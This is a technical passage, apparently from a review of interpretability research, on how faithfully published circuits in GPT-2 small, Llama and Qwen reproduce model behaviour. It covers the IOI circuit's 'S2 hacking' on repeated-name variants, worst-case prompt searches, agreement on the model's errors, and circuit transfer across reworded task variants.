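On the variants, the parts of the model outside the circuit push, on balance, towards the wrong answer. The circuit can't explain why the model does poorly on TripleIO, because the circuit alone doesn't do poorly there.

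The same thing happens on a smaller scale with ordinary prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran the published circuit on 26,000 of them, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. The circuit gave the same wrong answer on only 14% of those 225. The test allowed only two answers, so the circuit chose the right name on the other 193 or so. These errors are too few to change the average logit difference much. On DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, the influences that cause such errors are strong enough to move the average.

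The circuit scores lower than the model on ordinary prompts and higher on the variants, so pooling the two can make the circuit look more faithful than it is on either. In an equal mix of ordinary and DoubleIO prompts, the model's average is (3.484 + 2.118) / 2 = 2.801 and the circuit's is (3.119 + 2.722) / 2 = 2.921, which gives a faithfulness of 1.04. That is closer to the perfect score of 1 than the circuit gets on ordinary prompts alone, but only because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. A more varied test set can therefore still hide these errors if researchers report only one average over all of it.

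### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to how the test switches off the rest of the model. They call the effect *S2 hacking* because S2 is the usual label for the second mention of the subject.

The published circuit is a list of heads at particular token positions. It keeps the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect repeated names, only at S2. It keeps the previous token heads only at the word after the subject's first mention, and all the other heads only at the last word of the prompt. On "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", this has the following consequences:

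1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads run at every token. They can flag a repeat at the second "Mary" and another at the second "John".
2. In the circuit, the heads that detect repeats survive only at the second "John". At the second "Mary" the test replaces their output with an average, which erases the signal that this name has occurred before.
3. The S-inhibition heads, reading from the last word of the prompt, therefore receive a signal that "John" is a repeat and no such signal about "Mary".
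4. They steer the name movers away from "John" and leave "Mary" alone.
5. The name movers copy "Mary".

A third "Mary" only adds another position where the test erases the signal, so the circuit should behave on TripleIO much as it does on ordinary prompts. The scores of 3.174 and 3.119 are consistent with this.

Earlier results from Wang and colleagues support individual steps of this account. They ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens and found that two of the duplicate token heads attend strongly to the previous occurrence of a repeated token. This behavior isn't specific to the subject of a sentence, so these heads should also respond to a second "Mary". They also replaced only the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on prompts where the two names had swapped roles. The model's average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, which means it preferred the subject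 about as strongly as it had preferred the indirect object. So if the S-inhibition heads receive a duplication signal for only one name, that signal largely determines which name the model prefers.

Nainani and colleagues looked at one of the four S-inhibition heads, head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero). In the full model, it attends to the repeated mention of the indirect object as well as to S2. In the circuit, with everything but S2 ablated, it uses only S2. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had seen on their adversarial prompts. The name movers in the full model therefore receive a signal to avoid both names, which would explain why the model's logit difference shrinks when the indirect object recurs. The circuit lacks the signal to avoid the indirect object.

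The circuit gets DoubleIO prompts right partly because the experimenter's position labels identify which name to suppress. Before running the test, the experimenter must mark which token in each prompt is S2, the subject's second mention. This is harmless on an ordinary prompt, where only the subject's name repeats and a simple check for repeats would find S2. On a DoubleIO prompt both names repeat, so only someone who already knows that John is the giver would keep the heads at the second "John" and ablate them at the second "Mary".

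Keeping or ablating each head at all token positions, rather than at specific ones, would close this route. Miller and colleagues, comparing earlier studies, list ACDC as using the first method and the IOI study as using the second. If a circuit keeps a duplicate token head at every position, that head also runs on the second "Mary", and both duplicate signals get through. The circuit's logit difference on the variants would then probably fall towards the model's. The 2.586 therefore depends partly on the scoring procedure, not only on the choice of heads. It is still a fair test of what Wang and colleagues published, since they made claims about positions and scored the circuit that way themselves.

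### Circuits found on the variants themselves

A poor score for a transferred circuit doesn't show what the model is doing instead, so Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit on each variant. They used path patching, the technique Wang and colleagues had used to find the original circuit.

Path patching measures how much one head affects the output through one route. The experimenter first records all activations on a clean prompt and on a counterfactual one. They then rerun the clean prompt with the sender head set to its counterfactual value and every other head held at its clean value, and record the input the receiving component would get. In a final run, they insert that input at the receiver and recompute everything after it. If the logit difference drops, the route from sender to receiver matters. The search repeats this procedure, working back from the logits towards the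 input.

The new circuits contained all the heads of the original (100% node overlap) and differed only in having additional input edges. The edge overlap was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, which mentions the indirect object more often. This fits the account of S2 hacking, in which the same heads also receive information from the extra mention of "Mary".

The new circuits had a faithfulness of 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.778 on TripleIO, which correspond to logit differences of about 1.62 and 0.95, compared with 2.722 and 3.174 for the fixed circuit. Unlike the fixed circuit's logit difference, the new circuits' logit difference falls when the model's does. The new circuits also show that most of the model's remaining preference for the right name passes through the original heads, even though the three-step algorithm can't account for that preference.

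They are not very good circuits, however. Each misses more than a fifth of the model's logit difference, while the original misses about a tenth on its own prompts. Applying Wu and colleagues' measure of unfaithfulness, the distance of the score from 1, gives an odd comparison:

| Prompts | Published circuit | Circuit found on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 0.285 | 0.235 |
| TripleIO | 1.586 | 0.222 |

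On DoubleIO, the published circuit matches the model only slightly less closely than the circuit discovered on DoubleIO itself, though the two err in opposite directions. Rai and colleagues later adopted the standard of comparing a transferred circuit with the variant's own circuit. By that standard, the original transfers almost as well as could be expected to DoubleIO but fails by a wide margin on TripleIO. The harm from using the wrong discovery prompts therefore depends heavily on how much the new prompts differ from the old ones, even along a single dimension such as the number of mentions.

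### Does the circuit generalise?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well", because it reuses all its components and mechanisms and only adds input edges. They note that it generalises even to prompts where the algorithm should fail. Their scores support part of this conclusion.

The evidence that the model reuses its heads is fairly strong. GPT-2 small could have had separate heads for sentences in which both names recur, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign of this with path patching. All three sets of prompts gave much the same list of heads that handle indirect objects. Franco and colleagues found related evidence with a different method. Their circuits for individual prompts fell into separate clusters, but many of the signals passing between heads recurred across templates. One reservation is that Nainani and colleagues knew the original circuit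 when they searched for the new ones, which made them more likely to find it again. Path patching also leaves room for judgement about which effects are large enough to keep. Wang and colleagues, for example, admitted that their rule for choosing the eight backup name movers was arbitrary.

Although the new circuits reuse the published circuit's heads, the published circuit itself is not faithful to the model on the changed prompts. On TripleIO prompts, its logit difference is 2.586 times the model's. The additional edges make up 15% or less of the new circuits, but they account for the difference between that score and one of 0.778. Reporting overlap alone would therefore have hidden a serious failure to reproduce the model's behaviour.

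The circuit's good performance on the variants is also weak evidence of generality because, under the S2 hacking explanation, it results from the ablation. The full model doesn't work that way on the same prompts. If it ignored the repeated "Mary", its logit difference would have stayed near 3.5. It is correct to say that the ablated model works where the circuit's algorithm should fail, but it is misleading to say this of GPT-2 small, because the algorithm partly does fail there. The model's confidence drops as the algorithm predicts, though by a smaller amount.

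The circuit has overfitted only if it is meant to explain indirect object identification beyond the original templates, as the name "IOI circuit" suggests. In that case, its unfaithfulness rises from 0.105 on ordinary prompts to 0.285 and 1.586 on the variants, which is overfitting by 0.18 and 1.48. Wang and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed to explain such prompts. They defined the task through their templates, reported the adversarial prompts themselves and said that their analysis did not cover the attention to the second "Mary". If the broader claim is the right test, the circuit's heads generalise much better than its list of positions. The original dataset could not have exposed the weakness in that list, because none of its prompts repeats any name except the subject's.

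Both variants change only how often one name occurs, in one small model. A circuit could hold under these changes and still fail when the sentence structure changes. Tests from 2026 with passive and reordered prompts were designed to check this.

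## Does a circuit match the model on every prompt from its own templates?

A faithfulness score is an average over many prompts, so a circuit can match the model's average while disagreeing with the model on particular prompts, even ones from the templates used to find it. Researchers who test a circuit on new wording therefore need to know how often it already fails on the original templates.

### The spread behind the average

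Miller and colleagues scored the published IOI circuit on each prompt separately. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. They worry that such a circuit's good average comes partly from very high and very low scores cancelling out.

A circuit can match the model on average without matching it on each prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the ratio of averages is 0.98, close to a perfect 1. But the ratios for the two prompts are 0.75 and 10, which average 5.4. Wang and colleagues reported the ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the per-prompt ratios instead, the same circuit scored substantially higher.

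Wu and colleagues consider this kind of spread largely benign. They again found a separate circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt, this time within one template. Most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. The extreme scores came from prompts on which the model's output hardly changed between the clean and counterfactual versions, so the formula divided by a number near zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

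They attribute the pattern to how each edge's contribution changes with the strength of the model's response. When the response is stronger, the important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only slightly more. On a prompt with a weak response, the minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total contribution, so a circuit of fixed size misses a larger share.

This is a good explanation for scores in the thousands of percent. But the circuit can still give a different answer from the model, because a small difference in their logits can reverse the answer when the model is nearly undecided.

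### Searching for the worst prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits do worst. It used the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which doesn't involve dividing by the model's score. Two of the circuits, for IOI and greater-than, are in GPT-2 small. The third, for a task called docstring, is in a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLP blocks. In this task, the model sees a Python function's parameters and a half-finished description of them, and must name the next parameter to describe.

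For each task they sampled 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, then used resample ablation to test the circuit on all one million possible pairs. In the original datasets, the two prompts in a pair were more alike. An IOI pair shared its place and object, a greater-than pair shared its event and century, and a docstring pair differed only in parameter names. They repeated the test on a million pairs matched in this way.

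| Task | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of $D$ means that the circuit gives that token a probability of $e^{-D}$. A divergence of 0.59 then corresponds to a probability of about 55%, 5.15 to about 0.6%, and 14.64 to about one in two million.

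In the worst IOI pair, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink. The model strongly favoured "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three answers were "them", "the" and "Daniel". "Them" is a sensible ending for the corrupted prompt, in which a third person gives something to a pair. The components outside the circuit had apparently carried enough information from the corrupted prompt into the output to outweigh the circuit's answer.

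Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit also did especially badly on these two objects in the upper percentiles. They suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit that are dormant in ordinary contexts. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the other four pairs, which all involved a basketball. The grouping does show that the circuit's accuracy depends on the object, which plays no role in the published algorithm. The dataset had only eight objects, so others could be worse.

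In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, a function with parameters named "file", "filename" and "files". In most of those seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", which wasn't a parameter of the clean function. Some components outside the circuit must therefore influence which parameter name the model outputs. Looking beyond the ten worst pairs did not confirm any general explanation of which docstring prompts the circuit does badly on.

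The greater-than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. In those pairs, the clean prompt had a late year, such as 1694, while the corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01, as all corrupted prompts did. Only five two-digit endings are later than 94, but 98 are later than 01, so the correct distributions for the two prompts are very different. If the model spread its probability evenly over the allowed endings, the divergence between the two would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. The observed maximum was 5.31, so this difference helps explain which pairs are worst but doesn't fully explain how bad they are.

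### Is free pairing too harsh?

The table gives some support to the objection that free pairing is unfair. With the original pairing, the mean divergence falls to about a ninth for IOI, a third for docstring and a twenty-sixth for greater-than. Most of the average error in the main experiment therefore seems to come from the pairing. (The drop for IOI may have another cause as well. The ten worst pairs in the main run all say "went to the", while the ten in the repeat all say "had a lot of fun at", so the two runs may have differed in wording too.)

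The argument for free pairing is that the circuit's proposed mechanism doesn't use the place or the object. If the explanation is right, changing them in the corrupted prompt while keeping the same template should make no difference. This is a fair test of the claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant to the task. It is a less fair test of the narrower claim that the circuit chooses between two names when the rest of the model supplies the right context. The original pairing tests that narrower claim.

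The IOI circuit still fails badly on some prompts under the original pairing. Its maximum divergence of 8.83 is more than 15 standard deviations above its mean. One pair, with a divergence of 7.07, has a prompt in which Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave a necklace. The model favoured "Stephen" and the circuit favoured "Jacob". In all ten of the worst pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit favoured the subject's name, which its algorithm is supposed to remove. Seven of those ten again involved a kiss or a necklace. The objection therefore accounts for the high averages, but not for the failures on individual prompts or their connection with the object.

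### How many prompts are enough?

A maximum over a sample can only underestimate the true worst case. Percentiles are easier to bound. Suppose a researcher wants an upper limit on the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, written $x_p$, with $p$ as a fraction. They draw $n$ independent pairs, sort the divergences from low to high, and take the value at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. This value, $\hat{x}_p$, falls below the true percentile only if at least that many draws happened to land below $x_p$. Each draw does so with probability $p$, so the chance that the limit holds is a binomial probability:

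$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\; p\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials.

For the 95th percentile, a margin of 0.01 and a required confidence of 95%, the formula gives $n$ = 1,282. The researcher uses the 1,231st smallest divergence as the limit, which leaves 51 above it. On average, 64 draws should exceed the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8. The limit is too low only if 51 or fewer draws exceed that percentile, which happens about 5% of the time.

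The divergences can follow any distribution, but the draws must be independent. A million pairs built from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts are not independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore cautiously count their main experiment as 1,000 draws, which gives about 92% confidence for the same percentile and margin. Rarer failures require more draws, for example 31,236 to be 99.9% sure of a limit on the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005.

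Even a correct limit on the 95th percentile doesn't restrict how bad the other 5% of pairs can be, and it applies only to the generator that produced the prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for circuits with a provable guarantee over a whole region of inputs. Its circuits were close to 100% robust, while circuits of comparable size from a sampling-based method were substantially less robust.

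### Right answers and wrong answers

A high divergence doesn't always mean a different answer, as the greater-than results show. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers directly, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. *Correct agreement* is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. *Error agreement* is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

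GPT-2 small got 884 wrong out of 100,000 IOI test prompts generated from the 15 templates. The circuits were scored on all 884 and on 10,000 of the rest. The results below are for mean ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published IOI circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
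| Edge pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

High overall agreement means little here because the model makes so few errors. A rule that always names the indirect object would match the model on 99.1% of the prompts and reproduce none of its errors, while the published circuit matches it on about 98.8%. The circuit that reproduced the most errors contains a fifth of the model's edges, far more than the 1–2% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for when they introduced EAP-IG.

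The three automated methods didn't favour right answers by design, since all of them chose edges by KL divergence from the model's own output.

The model's errors could be close calls that any small disturbance would flip. To test this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct prompt on which the model was about equally confident, with the gaps between its top two logits differing by at most 0.1. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. The published circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the difference shrank from 57 to 40 points. Close calls therefore explain some of the gap for EAP-IG but very little of it for the published circuit. This also limits Wu and colleagues' explanation, since the circuit's agreement with the model still differs between two groups of prompts with equally small margins.

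Errors are also rare in the discovery set, where they made up 135 of 13,000 IOI prompts. Giving them half of the total weight in ACDC raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. A discovery set with 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

### Where the gap shrinks

The gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on right answers and on errors is much smaller in some settings, though not always because the circuit matches the model better. Switching from mean to resample ablation cut the docstring circuit's gap from 41 to 8 points, but only because its agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%, while its agreement on errors barely changed. An EAP-IG docstring circuit with 500 edges is a better example. Under mean ablation, it reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of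 its right answers. The docstring model errs on about 35% of prompts, so errors were common during discovery.

Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing circuit methods. It includes ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of the right answers on the harder ARC questions and 54.9% of the errors. However, it reproduced only 46.7% of the right answers that matched the errors in confidence, so its lower score on errors came from the model's low confidence in those answers. But in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, a gap of 15 to 21 points remained on the easier questions at three circuit sizes, even after matching for confidence.

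A circuit can reproduce the model's right answers much more often than its errors even when errors are common in the discovery set. For Gemma-2 on the harder questions, errors made up 38% of the discovery examples, but a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the errors.

### Putting the missing heads back

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the published IOI circuit, which had reproduced 32 of the model's 225 errors on 26,000 held-out prompts. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one kind of token position. The search rewarded reproducing errors and penalised losing right answers and adding parts. They kept 63 additions, chosen without using the held-out prompts.

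The enlarged circuit reproduced 169 of the 225 errors, raising error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%. Correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 prompts. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point that had been considered acceptable. The enlarged circuit also has more than three times as many head-and-position pairs, which makes it harder to understand.

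Two controls help to show that the gain isn't trivial:

- **Random additions.** Any circuit gets closer to the full model as it grows. Random extensions with a matching structure had a median error agreement of 29.3%, and the best reached 41.3%.
- **A logit shift.** Adding a constant to the subject's logit makes the original circuit choose the subject more often, and so reproduce more errors, without restoring any computation. With the constant set to give the same correct agreement as the enlarged circuit, it reached only 20.4%.

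Another proposed remedy was to draw the replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong. This also raised error agreement, but a simple logit shift did at least as well, so the improvement is not evidence that the circuit had recovered the cause of the errors.

The 137 newly reproduced errors suggest what the published circuit lacked. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and the model wrongly answers "Courtney". The added heads pass information about the object to the S-inhibition heads. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only this altered inhibition signal into the published circuit, it gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

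They also tested the object's role by replacing what the added heads read at the object position with what those heads would have read if the object had been a snack. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads. The researchers couldn't tell which property of the object matters. A smaller group of errors involved five heads in the first layer that alter how the model represents the indirect object's name, making the name movers less likely to retrieve it.

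The object thus appears in two separate investigations of different failures. On the prompts with kisses and necklaces, the model was right and the circuit was wrong, whereas here the model itself was wrong.

In the inhibition result, most of the recovered errors pass through the circuit's own S-inhibition heads and name movers. This weakens a possible defence of the published circuit, that it was meant to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds and that errors on fewer than 1% of prompts come from unrelated interference. Nainani and colleagues similarly found that the model used the same heads with additional inputs on prompts that repeat both names. Here, though, the additional inputs mattered on prompts from the original templates.

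## Do automatically found circuits transfer to reworded or reordered versions of a task?

Wang and colleagues assembled the IOI circuit by hand, and Nainani and colleagues tested it only on prompts that repeat a name more often. Most newer circuits come from algorithms such as EAP-IG. Rai and colleagues tested such circuits on a much wider range of prompt changes. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, and scored each circuit on its own variant and on related ones.

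The four tasks are IOI, entity binding (recalling which object is in which box), addition, and sequence completion (continuing a list of names that appeared earlier in the prompt). Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts per variant to find the circuit and another 200 to test it. Every circuit consisted of the top 5% of the model's edges. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rai and colleagues excluded tasks that a model performed too poorly, so the GPT-2 results cover only IOI and sequence completion, and only the Llama results include addition.

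### What the variants change

Each variant keeps the rule that links the prompt to the answer and changes something else. These are the main kinds:

| Task | Change | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | None (ABBA order) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| IOI | BABA order | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| IOI | Passive voice | …John was given drink by | Mary |
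| IOI | Three people | When Mary, John, and Sam went…, John and Mary gave a drink to | Sam |
| IOI | Extra sentence | …Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to | Mary |
| IOI | Letters for names | When Person X and Person Y went…, Person X gave a drink to Person | Y |
| Entity binding | None (two objects) | The pen is in box B, the cup is in box F. Box B contains the | pen |
| Entity binding | Position | A list of eight objects, with a question about the first, second, … or eighth | |
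| Entity binding | List length | The same pattern with three to eight objects | |
| Entity binding | Vocabulary | Colours instead of letters for the boxes | |
| Addition | None | 10 + 50 = | 60 |
| Addition | Three numbers | 10 + 30 + 20 = | 60 |
| Addition | Phrasing | "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" or "How much is 20 plus 40?" | 60 |
| Sequence completion | Length of context | The model must match two, three or four earlier names to know which comes next | |

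Rai and colleagues say that the passive version of the IOI task preserves who gives and who receives, but in their example John now receives the drink and Mary gives it, so the answer is no longer the indirect object. The answer is still the name that occurs only once, so a circuit that works on passive prompts is better evidence for the three-step algorithm than for indirect object identification.

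Replacing names with letters also changes the sentence pattern. The model must answer after the word "Person" instead of "to", and "Person" comes before every label in the prompt. A circuit that fails on these prompts may be failing because of the new labels or the new sentence pattern.

### Loss and shortfall

Suppose a researcher finds circuit $C_i$ on variant $i$ and tests it on prompts $D_j$ from variant $j$. Rai and colleagues compare its faithfulness $f$ with that of the circuit found on variant $j$ itself:

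$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

This is the *shortfall*, the price of using a foreign circuit in place of the variant's own. It differs from the circuit's *loss* outside its own variant, which is $f(C_i, D_i) - f(C_i, D_j)$. The appendix scores for the two name orders in GPT-2 small show how far apart they can be:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA |
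|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The BABA circuit scores 0.85 on its own prompts and 0.55 on ABBA prompts, a loss of 0.30. But the circuit found on ABBA prompts scores only 0.59 there, so the BABA circuit's shortfall is 0.04. The ABBA circuit loses just 0.07 when it moves to BABA prompts, but its shortfall there is 0.33. Judged by shortfall, the BABA circuit transfers well and the ABBA circuit transfers badly, the opposite of what the losses suggest. Shortfall is the better guide to overfitting because it doesn't penalize the transferred circuit when a variant is hard for any circuit of that size.

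A small shortfall may be noise. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two bootstrap samples from a variant's 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both and recorded the absolute difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile as the variant's *noise floor*, $\epsilon$. A transfer fails when

$$\Delta_{i \to j} > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

The floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056. In the GPT-2 example, the BABA circuit therefore transfers to ABBA prompts, but the ABBA circuit fails on BABA prompts.

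The floor accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. It keeps the circuit fixed, so it leaves out how much the circuit would change if EAP-IG ran on another 600 prompts from the same variant. Méloux et al. and Wu et al. found that this variation can be large, so some of the failures may come from which prompts were used for discovery rather than from the change in wording.

### Results for 136 pairs

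Rai and colleagues compared two variants only if they differed in only one respect, such as voice or list length. This gave 137 pairs across the three models. They dropped one because its noise floor was about 1.22, which no plausible shortfall could exceed. In each of the other 136 pairs, both circuits transfer, only one does, or neither does.

| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way | Total |
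|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 | 21 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 | 101 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 | 136 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways, but results differ a lot by task, and the two tasks with the best results are partly special cases. Every sequence-completion circuit transferred, but those variants change only how much context the model has to match, not the wording. On the addition task, circuits still work after rewording for practical purposes. No shortfall exceeds about 0.03, and some pairs transfer only one way because the noise floor is as low as 0.013, so even a small shortfall counts as a failure. For example, a circuit found on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" scores 1.01 on the "How much is" phrasing, compared with 1.00 for the circuit found on that phrasing.

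The largest failures occur in entity binding, when the question asks about a different position in the list. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first object scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, 0.66 below the eighth-object circuit's 0.93 on the same questions. Rai and colleagues' main text describes this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but their appendix lists a score of 0.80 for the first-object circuit on its own questions, so its loss is 0.53. The eighth-object circuit scores 1.22 on first-object questions, so the pair counts as transferring in one direction.

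Earlier work suggests that position may matter. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, retrieve one item from a list of paired items. They patched the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. For the first and last items, the models mostly used the item's place in the list. In the middle of a 20-item list, this positional signal became less precise, and the models relied more on two other mechanisms, one that looks an item up by its partner and one that points directly to the item.

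That account doesn't fully explain the Qwen result, because it applies equally to both ends of the list. The first-position circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on positions two to seven and collapses only at the eighth. The model may use an object's position in the list at both ends but pass the information along different edges. Rai and colleagues also used shorter lists, of eight objects instead of 20.

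### How much the count depends on a few circuits

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and 98 of those vary either the position or the length of the list. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 transfer one way and four don't transfer in either direction. The pairs are also not independent, because eight position variants give 28 pairs per model and a single poor circuit affects seven of them.

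Rai and colleagues suggest that a pair transfers one way when one mechanism includes the other, or when two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. One-way transfer can also happen because EAP-IG found a poor circuit for one variant. In Qwen, the circuit found on three-object lists scores only 0.41 on those lists, while the circuits from other lengths score between 0.82 and 1.55 on them. Every other circuit therefore passes on three-object prompts, and the three-object circuit fails everywhere else. This one circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs, and those six provide little evidence about whether Qwen handles three objects differently from four.

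Position five in Qwen has a similar problem. The circuit found on that position scores 0.75 on its test prompts, and six of the seven circuits found on other positions do better there, so position five's circuit isn't a reliable standard for how well a circuit of that size could do.

The rule is also one-sided, since it penalises a transferred circuit for scoring too low but never for scoring too high. In Qwen, the circuit for eight-object lists scores 1.98 on two-object lists, about twice the model's own performance, and counts as a successful transfer. The published IOI circuit, which far outscored the model on Nainani and colleagues' TripleIO prompts, would pass this test too. (Qwen answers only 67.8% of the two-object prompts correctly, against 98.2% with five objects, so a small gap between the full model and the empty circuit may be inflating these scores.)

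Measuring each circuit's distance from 1 instead would change the count in both directions. The Qwen circuits for five, seven and eight objects score 1.42, 1.52 and 1.98 on two-object lists, where the two-object circuit scores 1.11. All three would fail by more than the largest noise floor. The two-object circuit already falls short on the longer lists, so three pairs that now transfer one way would transfer neither way. Qwen's third and eighth positions are one of the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers, partly because the eighth-position circuit scores 0.96 on third-position questions and the third position's own circuit scores 1.08. The eighth-position circuit matches the model more closely on those questions, so this pair would transfer one way.

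Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence that variants use different mechanisms. Three of the other six fail by a narrow margin in one direction. For example, the circuit for Qwen's eighth position falls short on the fourth by 0.059, where the floor is 0.053. They tested 272 directions in all, so a few margins this small could arise by chance. The remaining three pairs fail by much wider margins: letters against names in GPT-2 and in Llama, and the first against the eighth position in Llama, where the shortfalls are 0.39 and 0.18 and the floor is 0.12.

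### Which changes hurt IOI circuits most

The table below gives the shortfall for every IOI pair, calculated from the appendix scores. In each cell, the first number is the shortfall when a circuit found on the first kind of prompt is tested on the second kind, and the second number is for the reverse. A negative number means the transferred circuit scored higher than the variant's own circuit.

| Kinds of prompt | GPT-2 small | Llama | Qwen |
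|---|---|---|---|
| Names, letters | 0.27, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.27 |
| Two people, three people | 0.14, 0.05 | 0.41, −0.08 | 0.14, −0.02 |
| Three people, extra sentence | −0.16, 0.19 | 0.06, 0.24 | −0.03, 0.21 |
| ABBA, BABA | 0.33, 0.04 | 0.14, −0.16 | 0.04, 0.01 |
| ABBA, passive | 0.03, 0.24 | 0.03, −0.09 | 0.13, −0.14 |
| BABA, passive | −0.33, 0.13 | −0.14, 0.10 | 0.15, −0.12 |
| Two people, extra sentence | −0.05, 0.18 | 0.15, −0.02 | −0.01, 0.05 |

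Replacing names with letters is the only change that breaks transfer in both directions in all three models. Adding a third person also hurts transfer a lot, but mostly in one direction. Circuits found on two-person prompts fall short by 0.14 to 0.41 on three-person prompts, whereas circuits found on three-person prompts do about as well on two-person prompts as the circuits found there. On this evidence, a researcher who can use only one discovery set would do better with the three-person prompts.

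Switching to the passive hurts less. The worst shortfall for an active-voice circuit on passive prompts is 0.15, even though the sentence reverses who gives and who receives. This is consistent with a circuit that detects the repeated name and ignores the grammar. The extra sentence, which mentions the indirect object again as in Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO prompts, hurts two-person circuits only in Llama.

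Name order has a large effect in GPT-2, as the ABBA and BABA clusters that Franco and colleagues found there would suggest, and almost none in Qwen. Rai and colleagues' standard two-person dataset pools both orders. In GPT-2, the circuit found on the pooled prompts scores 0.73 on the pooled test set and 0.76 on BABA prompts, but only 0.40 on ABBA prompts. The pooled score therefore gives almost no indication of how poorly the circuit does on ABBA prompts.

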